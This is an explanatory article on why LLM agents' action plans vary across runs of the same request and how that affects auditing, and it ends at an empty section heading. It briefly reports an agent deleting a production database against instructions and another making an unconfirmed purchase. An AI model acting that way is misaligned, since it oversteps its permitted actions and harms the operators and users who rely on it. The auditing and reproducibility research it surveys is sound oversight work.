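# Variability of LLM-generated action plans and what it means for auditing agents

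## What is an agent's plan, and what does auditing it involve?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that generates text, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, edit code, query databases and run parts of their IT systems. An agent given the same request twice may look things up in a different order, pay a different sum, or settle a case that it handed to a human the first time. People who check agents therefore can't assume, as they usually can with conventional business software, that a program which handled an input properly once will do so again. This affects every stage of their work, from approving what an agent proposes to do to finding out afterwards what it did.

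### The agent loop

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent has four tools, which are functions that the shop's programmers have made available to the model. `get_order` fetches the details of an order, `check_policy` returns the shop's refund policy for a case, `issue_refund` sends money to the customer, and `escalate` passes the case to an employee. The shop's one firm rule is that the agent must check the policy before issuing any refund.

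A customer writes that a lamp from order A173 arrived broken and asks for the money back. The software around the model assembles an input from the customer's message, the shop's standing instructions and the descriptions of the four tools. The model then generates some text. This could be ordinary prose, but here it is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to pass to it:

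`{"tool": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A173"}}`

The model cannot open the order database itself, so the surrounding software reads the tool call, runs `get_order`, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then generates again with the order in its input, and the next output might be a call to `check_policy`. The cycle continues until the model writes a final reply or the software stops it.

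*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, uses a refund dispute as its example and divides the agent's loop into rounds. Each round starts from a state, which is everything available to the system at that moment: the goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, the tools, and the condition of the outside world, such as the order database and the clock. The model generates text from the state, the software extracts an action from that text, and the action returns a result. The text, action and result all become part of the next round's state, so a small difference in the generated text can alter everything after it. For example, a call that looks up an order differs by only a few tokens (the words and word-pieces a model generates) from a call that escalates the case.

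*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word "harness" for the code that runs between model calls. The harness parses and runs the tool calls, builds the model's input, shortens the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes memory. Coding harnesses running the same model have differed by up to 40 times in the tokens they used per solved task, so an auditor who knows only which model an agent runs on knows rather little about the agent. The harness also determines whether an auditor will later have the records they need.

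### Plan, trajectory and trace

People use "plan" loosely for several things that an auditor has to keep apart. In the strict sense, a plan is an agent's statement, made before execution, of the steps it intends to take. The refund agent might write that it will look up the order, check the policy, and refund the customer if the policy allows it. The trajectory is the sequence of actions the agent actually takes in one run, with their arguments and results. The trace is the stored record of that trajectory. Each can differ from the others. An agent may write that it will check the policy and then issue the refund without checking, which is a plan-execution gap. A harness may log that the agent called `issue_refund` but omit the amount, so the trace is missing part of the trajectory.

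*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, defines a plan more strictly, as a finite sequence $\pi = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ of concrete actions drawn from the agent's tools, each paired with the state just before it runs. This definition suits a program that has to check plans, because every $a_i$ is specific. The refund agent's prose plan does not meet it, since "refund the customer if the policy allows it" contains a condition and does not state an amount. The agent could not have supplied the amount at that point because it had not yet fetched the order.

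Many agents never write a full plan. In ReAct, a common design from 2023, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this kind of loop in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* to test models on general assistant tasks such as web research. The reasoning may mention later steps, but the model chooses each action only after it has the result of the previous one, so the complete sequence exists only once the run is over. Anyone who wants to inspect a plan beforehand must instruct the agent to write one, and must then consider whether the agent will follow it.

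Hydari and Iqbal recommend that the trace include much more than the final answer, which often doesn't show where two runs diverged. Their list includes the input the harness constructed, the model's raw output, the action parsed from it, the tool's result, any retries, and any decision by a guardrail (a check that can stop an action). Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that even when every event is visible, reviewers must still work out which actions and checks support a particular conclusion. Their system groups the raw records and links each claim an agent makes to the evidence for it.

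### How much there is to audit

A refund takes three or four tool calls, and a reviewer can read the whole trace in a couple of minutes. Agents in late 2026 take on far longer work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements by the AI testing organisation METR, rates tasks by how long a human expert needs for them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, added to the series in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Time horizons measure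 how difficult a task is rather than how long the agent runs, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The measurements also come largely from software work.

The pattern is similar at OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 35% without human help in October 2026, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

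Mistakes in such work can be hard to undo. Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents from 2025. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Kim and colleagues argue that as agents do more and work faster, the bottleneck moves from producing work to auditing it.

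### Three audit tasks

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the ability to determine whether an agent complied with its rules and to assign responsibility. Auditability is the system property that makes accountability possible. Auditing is reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence. The researchers counted 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects, which they take as a sign that even basic prerequisites for auditability are widely missing.

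Their definition of auditing is retrospective. Those responsible for an agent also want to check it before and while it acts, so Dantas and colleagues allow for checks before, during and after it acts. In this broader sense, auditing an agent covers three tasks, and each places different requirements on the plan.

**Pre-approval** means that a person or program accepts a plan before the agent executes any of it. The approver is often the user or an employee of the operator, the company that deploys the agent. Programmers routinely do something similar when they review a coding assistant's output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues credit this review with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. An approver needs a plan complete enough to judge, with arguments wherever they matter. For example, a manager who approves "refund the customer if the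 policy allows it" has not approved a particular sum. The approver also needs some assurance that the trajectory will match the plan.

**Policy verification** means checking plans or trajectories against rules. The operator usually does this with software, and its internal auditors may also review a sample of traces. They need a policy specification, which is a rule precise enough for a program to check, and the agent's steps in a form the rule can be applied to. Dantas and colleagues give the example that authentication must come before data access. The shop's rule has the same form. A sequence $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ obeys it if, for every $i$ where $a_i$ is a call to `issue_refund`, there is some $j < i$ where $a_j$ is a call to `check_policy`. A program can quickly test this on a list of tool calls, but if the plan is written in prose, a person or another model must first translate it into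 steps.

**Incident reconstruction** begins after something has gone wrong. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an operator must establish why the agent took an action, which input caused it, and whether any recovery returned the system to a safe state. This work depends far more on the trace than on the plan. A stated plan is evidence of what the agent set out to do, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of agents that trade securities, recommends that investigators test the agent's own account against records the agent cannot alter.

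Internal auditors and regulators may take up any of these tasks, usually indirectly, by examining whether the operator's checks work. The finance survey borrows a scale from earlier research for grading an operator's claims. If a shop tells a regulator that its agent always checks the policy, the claim is asserted. If the shop's own audit team tests the claim, it is validated within the institution. Only an independent assessor can move it to the highest level, verified. The survey suggests that a language model could help sift the evidence, provided that deterministic software produces that evidence and a human signs off. It also warns that people tend to defer to automated findings, so the human should check the cited records rather than rely on the model's summary.

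### Three runs of one request

Suppose the shop tests its agent by submitting the message about the broken lamp three times.

| Run | First call | Second call | Third call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `get_order` | `check_policy` | `issue_refund`, 80 dollars |
| B | `get_order` | `check_policy` | `issue_refund`, 95 dollars |
| C | `check_policy` | `get_order` | `escalate` |

None of the runs breaks the shop's rule, because the policy check comes before the refund in A and B, and C has no refund. A program that checks only the names and order of the tools would pass all three runs and treat A and B as identical.

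Yet B pays out 15 dollars more than A. Say the lamp cost 80 dollars and delivery 15. If the policy covers delivery on broken goods, A has short-changed the customer, and if it does not, B has overpaid. The auditor can tell which only if the trace includes what `check_policy` returned. Should the two stored results differ, perhaps because an employee edited the policy between the runs, both sums could be right and the agent would not be to blame. (Agents vary for reasons inside the model as well as outside it.)

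C is harder to judge. Reading the policy before fetching the order may be harmless, or it may mean the agent consulted the policy without the facts it needed. Escalating takes an employee's time and makes the customer wait, but it doesn't misdirect any money. If the policy requires every claim above 50 dollars to go to a human, C is the only correct run of the three.

An auditor who had seen only run A would not have known that the agent could also act as it did in the other two. That hardly matters for reconstructing an incident, since one good trace can show what happened, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether to let the agent work with customers, because a single trace is only one sample of what the agent might do.

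### Consistency and correctness

Much of the variation in an agent's output is harmless. Two replies to a customer can differ in every sentence and still mean the same thing. Hydari and Iqbal are concerned only with differences in action, which can look trivial in the text. For example, a database query for customers whose status is "active" is nearly identical to one for customers whose status is "active" or "pending", but the two return different sets of customers.

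Even differences in action need not be errors. A coding agent asked to add input checks to a login form might start with the user interface, the server, or the tests, and produce equally good code each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that rigidly repeats one sequence may be easier to audit but less able to adapt to unexpected obstacles. An agent can also be consistently wrong. If the policy allows 80 dollars and the refund agent pays 95 on every run, comparing runs will not reveal the error.

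An agent is correct when its conduct matches the policy or the task, and consistent when its runs match each other. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the rest. Consistent failures are easier to manage, because an operator can find those tasks and keep the agent away from them. Inconsistency also creates a fairness problem. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuses it on the other two, which exposes the airline to complaints and possibly to legal liability, whichever decision was right.

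Rabanser and colleagues grant that agents would become consistent if models improved until they always succeeded, but point out that current agents are well short of this on realistic tasks. Even perfect success would make only the outcomes consistent. An agent that paid the right refund every time could still fetch the order first on some runs and read the policy first on others, and a checker that compared each run with one approved sequence would flag these harmless differences.

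## Why does the same request produce different plans?

Runs of an agent differ because the software picks tokens at random, the hardware introduces rounding errors, and the agent's environment changes between runs. Operators can switch off the random choice with one setting, and those who run their own models can now remove the effect of rounding errors with fairly little overhead. Model settings cannot prevent changes in the environment, such as an employee editing the refund policy or an order changing status.

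### How a model picks a token

A model generates text one token at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a number that the operator chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly.

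Hydari and Iqbal give an example in which a support agent is about to name one of four actions. (They treat each name as a single token, though a real model would write it in several pieces.) The scores stay the same and only the temperature changes:

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| `escalate_case` | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
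| `ask_clarify` | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| `deny_request` | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software then draws a number between 0 and 1 to pick the token. At temperature 1, any draw below 0.637 gives a lookup, and a draw between 0.637 and 0.839 gives an escalation. With a draw of 0.70, the agent therefore hands the case to an employee. At temperature 0.5, the agent looks up the order on the same draw, because any draw below 0.869 now gives a lookup. It still does something else on about 13% of runs.

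The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose entire output follows from a starting number called the seed. Two runs with the same seed, input and probabilities pick the same first token. That token joins the input, so both runs compute the same probabilities for the second token and pick the same one, and so on to the end. Random sampling with a fixed seed is therefore repeatable as long as the probabilities do not change.

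At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so serving software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding. Since this involves no random draw, one would expect the same request to always produce the same text.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

The best-known test of that expectation appeared in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The company sent a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

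The variation in plans comes from rounding combined with the way servers group requests. Engineers often blame it instead on the many parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU), which may finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that explanation wrong for text generation. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times returns exactly the same result each time.

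Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer. The GPU programs that do this, called kernels, add in an order that depends on the amount of work. A server normally processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up one request's numbers alone. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums, which may change the last digits of the result.

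The server would produce the same output if it received the same batch again. But a customer with a broken lamp can't control who else is using the server, so the shop sees results that vary with load. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on the other requests in its batch. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

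Such tiny errors change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, imagine a recipe in which "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, so a slight change reverses their order. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model over 32,640 token choices, first with each sequence alone and then in batches of 32. The top choice changed 62 times. All 62 changes were among the 1,405 choices where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

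Their measurements also show that an auditor who tests a system at only one input length could wrongly conclude that it is deterministic. Batching had no effect on one model's scores with 512-token inputs, but with 384-token inputs, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps.

Rounding also affects plans above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examined the probabilities instead of the text and found that batching shifts them noticeably between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less near 0 or 1. A fixed seed cannot compensate for this. In the refund example, a draw of 0.6375 gives an escalation when the lookup has a probability of 0.637, but a lookup if rounding has raised that probability to 0.638.

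### What deterministic serving costs

Batch-invariant kernels always add numbers in the same order, even when another order would be faster. In Thinking Machines Lab's first test, 1,000 short requests to an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds on a standard server and 42 seconds with the improved batch-invariant kernels, or 61.5% longer. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The workloads differed, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. LMSYS called its deterministic mode significantly slower and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

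The slowdown from deterministic serving has since shrunk considerably, though not in the standard tools. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models spread over four GPUs. The deterministic modes of SGLang and its main open-source rival, vLLM, took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the same programs with their normal settings. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. The paper reports that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises because the serving program switches between kernels according to the batch. Detent fixes the few values that determine this choice. An operator has to tune those values to the expected traffic, and in the worst mismatch measured, responses took more than four times as long as with the right tuning.

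Other designs also aim to make outputs repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the standard kernels but pads every batch to a fixed shape, and handles 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant serving. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese laboratory's report on its own model, describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout training and serving with "minimal performance overhead". An operator that runs its own model can no longer easily cite cost as a reason not to offer repeatable outputs.

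A claim that serving software is "deterministic" is still worth checking, because batching is only one of the things a server varies. It may also process a long input in chunks of different sizes, or reuse work stored from an earlier request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that covers all of these. With the model's weights, the number format and the relevant hardware and software held fixed, a system is deterministic if any two requests with the same input and the same initial state of the random number generator produce bit-for-bit identical scores and identical tokens at every position that both runs reach.

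By this standard, the existing deterministic modes had gaps. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched on every comparison. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, Qin and colleagues found mismatches in every category they tested, in both vLLM's and SGLang's modes. In one vLLM configuration, only 193 of 296 comparisons matched when the researchers varied the batch. Their own server, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof of determinism and matched on all 5,488 comparisons, but it runs more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode. A mismatch in the scores does not always change a token. But agents are more exposed to these mismatches than chatbots with short conversations, because an agent resends its growing history at every round and the server has already processed most of it.

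None of this helps a company that uses a provider's model over the internet, because the provider decides how to run it. OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" that helps them notice changes on its side. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" outputs when a seed is set.

### What a seed cannot fix

Suppose the shop ran its own model on a perfectly deterministic server with a fixed seed. Its agent could still act differently tomorrow, because the server guarantees the same output only for the same input. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation into layers, which look like this for the refund agent:

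| Where variation enters | Example | What holds it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The draw picks `escalate` instead of `get_order` | A fixed seed, or temperature zero |
| Model serving | A busy server reverses a near-tie | Batch-invariant serving on the same model and hardware |
| The model's input | A document search returns last month's policy | A saved copy of the complete input |
| The harness | A tool takes too long and the harness retries | The same parser, retry rules and timing |
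| Tools and environment | The order has changed from "shipped" to "delivered" | Recorded or simulated tool results |

Changes in the model's input are easy to overlook because the customer's message may be identical while the rest of the input differs. An agent with memory might save a note about the customer on the first run and read it on the second, so the two runs have different inputs. Many harnesses also insert the date. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, the agent should treat the same message differently on day 30 and day 31.

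Two runs that begin with the same plan and seed can still act differently, because retries depend on when tools respond, which nobody sets in advance. Suppose `issue_refund` sends the money but its confirmation arrives too late. In one run, the agent might call the tool again and refund the customer twice, while in another it might check the order, see the payment and stop.

In Hydari and Iqbal's notation, the result of an action is $O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r; E_r)$, where $A_r$ is the action in round $r$ and $E_r$ is the state of the outside world at that moment. An operator can fix $E_r$ in a test by giving the agent recorded results. In live use, the operator can't fix it and wouldn't want to, since an agent that ignored a change in the policy or the order would be useless. Much of this variation is therefore correct behavior, and an auditor needs records of the inputs to distinguish it from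 the rest.

The model can change as well. Joshi and colleagues point out that cloud providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling anyone. A shop that tested its agent in March may be running a different model in June. A changed fingerprint would alert the shop but wouldn't restore the old model.

### How small differences grow

Each round of the agent's loop feeds into the next, so once two runs differ in one action, they work from different inputs.Hence, a shared seed no longer ensures that their later actions match.

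The risk builds up quickly over a long run. Suppose an agent takes its usual action 98% of the time at each step and does something else the other 2%, regardless of what happened earlier. The chance that a run of 20 steps leaves the usual path at some point is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

or about one run in three. If an auditor compares two runs with each other, both must have stayed on the path to match, which happens only about 45% of the time ($0.98^{40}$). Over 100 steps, 87% of runs leave the path. To bring that down to 5%, the operator would have to cut the chance of a departure at each step from 2% to about 0.05%.

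The 2% is an illustration, but the same arithmetic fits real data on tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a small model answer 256 school maths problems both one at a time and in batches of 32. About 0.65% of the token choices differed between the two. At that rate, with an average answer of 119 tokens, about 54% of the answers should differ somewhere, and 53.8% did.

In practice, a few steps account for most of the risk of divergence. If 19 of the agent's 20 steps are certain and the remaining one has a 40% chance of going another way, the average is still 2% per step, but 40% of runs diverge instead of 33%. This case is still easier to audit because a single decision accounts for all of the variation.

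Responses that diverge also often reach the same final answer. When Xin and colleagues put 1,319 maths problems to a standard SGLang server at three levels of load, one model's text changed on 790 of them and its final answer on only 33. But Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which accuracy on the same test moved by double-digit percentages between temperature-zero runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worse in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows. Many agents run on reasoning models.

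### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also try to train the variation out of the model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty penalised their small model during training whenever its top two scores came too close together. The share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but the share of problems the model solved also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The training made near-ties rarer but did not shrink the rounding errors, so it could not guarantee the same output every time.

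In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained on the behaviour of whole runs. They built a network that predicts how much two runs from the same starting point will diverge, and rewarded the agent's model for keeping that prediction low. Run-to-run variation in the agent's progress on each task fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 50.5%, and rose by 14.2% in the eighth. The main tests used only eight tasks with eight runs each, so the percentages are rough. In the combination that got worse, the agent's average progress on one task dropped from 0.375 to 0.125. Abichandani and colleagues conclude that training for consistency can reinforce failure as well as success.

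### The objection that determinism hides risk

Joshi and colleagues reject determinism as a goal. They argue that a model assigns a probability to every possible output, and that a deterministic run shows only one of those outputs. Suppose that on the lamp complaint the refund agent's model gives `escalate` a probability of 0.51 and `issue_refund` a probability of 0.49. On a batch-invariant server at temperature zero, a thousand test runs would all escalate, and the auditor would not learn that the model was almost as likely to issue a refund. A customer who worded the complaint a little differently might get a refund.

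In experiments, models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts failed substantially more often when the researchers reworded or reordered the prompts. Rare but dangerous outputs appeared only when the researchers sampled many times and varied the prompts. They also say that determinism helps an attacker, because an exploit that works once will work every time.

This is a good argument against testing an agent only at temperature zero, but a much weaker one against deterministic serving, which works at any temperature. LMSYS gave SGLang a sampler that computes its random noise from the seed, so the same input and seed always yield the same token, even above temperature zero. An example in vLLM's batch invariance documentation uses a temperature of 0.7. An auditor could therefore run the lamp complaint at temperature 1 under 1,000 different seeds, see roughly 490 refunds, and reproduce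 any one of them exactly as long as the tools return the same results. An ordinary server would show the same spread of behaviour, but the auditor could not rely on being able to reproduce a worrying run. Hydari and Iqbal similarly recommend using seeded runs to diagnose a problem and many varied runs to measure how the agent behaves in production.

The number of runs an auditor needs depends on how rare the behaviour is. If the agent does something on 1% of runs, the auditor needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since $1 - 0.99^{299} \approx 0.95$. If it happens once in a thousand runs, the auditor needs about 3,000. That many runs is practical for a refund but may not be for a task that takes hours.

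Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how much rounding will matter. Similarly, an auditor who could see the split of 0.51 to 0.49 would recognise a close call without repeating the run. This works less well for a model that reasons at length before it acts, because the reasoning may make the tool's name almost certain before the model writes it. The close call then lies somewhere earlier in the text.

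The auditor also has to vary the customer's wording, the order data and the tool results, because running the same request with more seeds will not reveal behaviour that only an unusual input triggers. This also applies to a shop that deploys its agent at temperature zero, because its customers will describe a broken lamp in different words.

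## How much do plans vary between runs of the same agent?

On short tasks, an agent given the same request several times usually calls much the same tools, but it often changes their order or the values it passes to them. Several researchers measured this in 2026. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they used different models, tasks and measures. All of them compared trajectories rather than stated plans, because their agents chose each action as they went.

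### Scoring the three refund runs

How much the refund agent's three runs differ depends on the measure. Runs A and B ended in refunds of $80 and $95, while run C checked the policy before fetching the order and then escalated the case.

A common measure uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of tool names into another. If two sequences $s$ and $s'$ have an edit distance of $d(s, s')$, their similarity is

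$$1 - \frac{d(s, s')}{\max(|s|, |s'|)}$$

where $|s|$ is the number of calls in $s$. Rabanser and colleagues average this over every pair of runs, and so does Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*. A and B call the same tools in the same order, so their similarity is 1. Turning A into C takes three edits, as many as there are calls, so their similarity is 0, and the same goes for B and C. The average is 0.33.

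Rabanser and colleagues also use a measure that ignores order. They work out what share of a run's calls went to each tool, then compare the shares of two runs by their Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of shares and $m$ is their average, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

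The divergence between two runs is 0 when each tool has the same share of calls in both, and 1 when the runs have no tool in common. In run A, the order lookup, the policy check and the refund each account for a third of the calls. Run C has the same shares, except that an escalation replaces the refund. The two shared tools add nothing to the divergence between A and C, while the refund and the escalation add a sixth each, for a total of a third. The divergence between B and C is also a third, and between A and B it is 0. The average across the three pairs is 0.22, and subtracting it from 1 gives a consistency of 0.78.

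Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, uses the first run as the reference, as an investigator might when replaying a recorded case, and calculates the share of runs, including the first, that match it. If A is the reference, A and B have the same tool sequence, so the score is 0.67. They also reach the same decision if refunds of different sizes count as one decision, which gives 0.67 again. If the arguments must match too, only A does, and the score is 0.33. This is the lowest possible score for three runs because the reference always matches itself. If C were the reference, all three scores would be 0.33.

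One can also ignore the path and measure only whether each run succeeds. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of its runs at a task, Rabanser and colleagues define its outcome consistency as $(2p - 1)^2$, which is 1 when all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 when half succeed. If only one of the three refund outcomes is correct, the agent scores 0.11, whichever one it is. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36.

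| Measure | What it ignores | Score for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Edit-distance similarity of tool sequences | Arguments | 0.33 |
| Consistency of tool frequencies | Arguments and order | 0.78 |
| Agreement with A on tool sequence | Arguments | 0.67 |
| Agreement with A on the decision | The path and the sum | 0.67 |
| Agreement with A on tools and arguments | Nothing in the calls | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | Everything except success | 0.11 |

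If the shop required a score of at least 0.7, its agent would pass on tool frequencies and fail on every other measure. An agent that fetched the order, issued the refund and only then checked the policy would get a perfect score for matching run A's tool frequencies, even though it broke the shop's one firm rule. An auditor therefore has to decide which differences matter before choosing a measure.

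### How far the runs differed

Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's email address and sending her a message. Each model did each task ten times at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so the variation came from the models. The tool sequences had an average edit-distance similarity of 0.87, but final replies to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

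Arguments varied more than tool sequences, with an average consistency of 0.69. At each step, Yagubyan divides the number of argument values two runs share by the number of distinct values across both runs. If `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, and two runs use the same order number but different amounts, they share one of three distinct values and score 0.33 on that step.

The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 probably exaggerates how much more the arguments vary than the tool sequences. Yagubyan's argument score is zero at any step where two runs call different tools. Suppose one run calls five different tools, and another makes the same five calls after an extra one at the start. The tools then differ at every step, so argument consistency is zero, even though the five shared calls pass identical values and the tool sequences have a similarity of 0.83. Yagubyan acknowledges that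 the argument score mixes differences in tool sequence with differences in arguments.

Vague requests made agents less consistent. Four of the 19 tasks were deliberately underspecified, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". On these, argument consistency averaged 0.52, against 0.72 on the rest, and tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.79, against 0.89. Yagubyan concludes that operators would gain more consistency by clarifying requests than by switching models, but the comparison uses two statistics with different scales. On the same scale, vagueness accounts for about 9% of the variation in argument consistency and the choice of model for about 8%. Clarifying requests may still be the easier remedy where an operator writes the requests itself. A shop can't write its customers' requests, and if it tests its agent only on clearly worded complaints, it will probably overestimate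 how consistent the agent is.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) counted distinct action sequences instead. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose answers require combining facts from two documents, and the agent could only search, open a document or give its answer. At temperature 0.7, ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 distinct sequences with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 with GPT-5, 3.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B.

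Much of this variation came from random sampling. In a smaller test with 20 questions and five runs each, Claude and Gemini produced a single sequence per question at temperature zero, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 sequences and Llama 2.3. Accuracy hardly changed with temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini at first produced identical sequences on more than 99% of runs, because the service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta set a second sampling option. An auditor who missed this would have greatly overestimated the agent's repeatability.

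Khatchadourian tested agents on three financial tasks: triaging alerts about suspicious transactions, checking trades against investment limits, and resolving data errors. The study covered seven models at temperature zero, with up to 50 cases per task and three to eight runs per case, for a total of 4,705 runs. The table below gives the results on transaction alerts for the six models that used tools. The first two columns of figures are the share of alerts on which every run agreed.

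| Model | Same decision | Same trajectory | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86% | 92% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 66% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 44% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 44% | 69% |

Both Claude models repeated their decisions far more often than their trajectories. The gap was wider on the data errors, where Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84% of cases and its trajectory on 26%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost no gap on the alerts. Khatchadourian defines a matching trajectory as one with the same tools and arguments but labels the results as tool sequences, so some mismatches may be differences in arguments alone.

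*ARIA* (2026), which describes an agent that checks car infotainment systems for bugs, also found in a small test that verdicts were mostly consistent between runs. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through six scenarios five times each, and 25 of the 30 runs matched the most common outcome for their scenario. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict, although runs of the most complex scenario ended in all three possible outcomes (working, bug and error).

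Rabanser and colleagues tested the widest range of models, 15 in all, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, which the researchers call a "what but not when" pattern. Part of this pattern is built into the measures. Any change in action frequencies requires edits, but reordering actions lowers only the edit-distance score, so the frequency score can never be the lower of the two for the same set of runs. Only the size of the gap between the two scores is evidence about the agents, and Rabanser and colleagues describe it as substantial.

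They also found low outcome consistency in every model. In an earlier result that Mehta cites, for example, GPT-4o succeeded on customer-service tasks 60% of the time on a single attempt, but on all of eight attempts only 25% of the time. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row less than 2% of the time. The model must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

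### Are consistent agents more often right?

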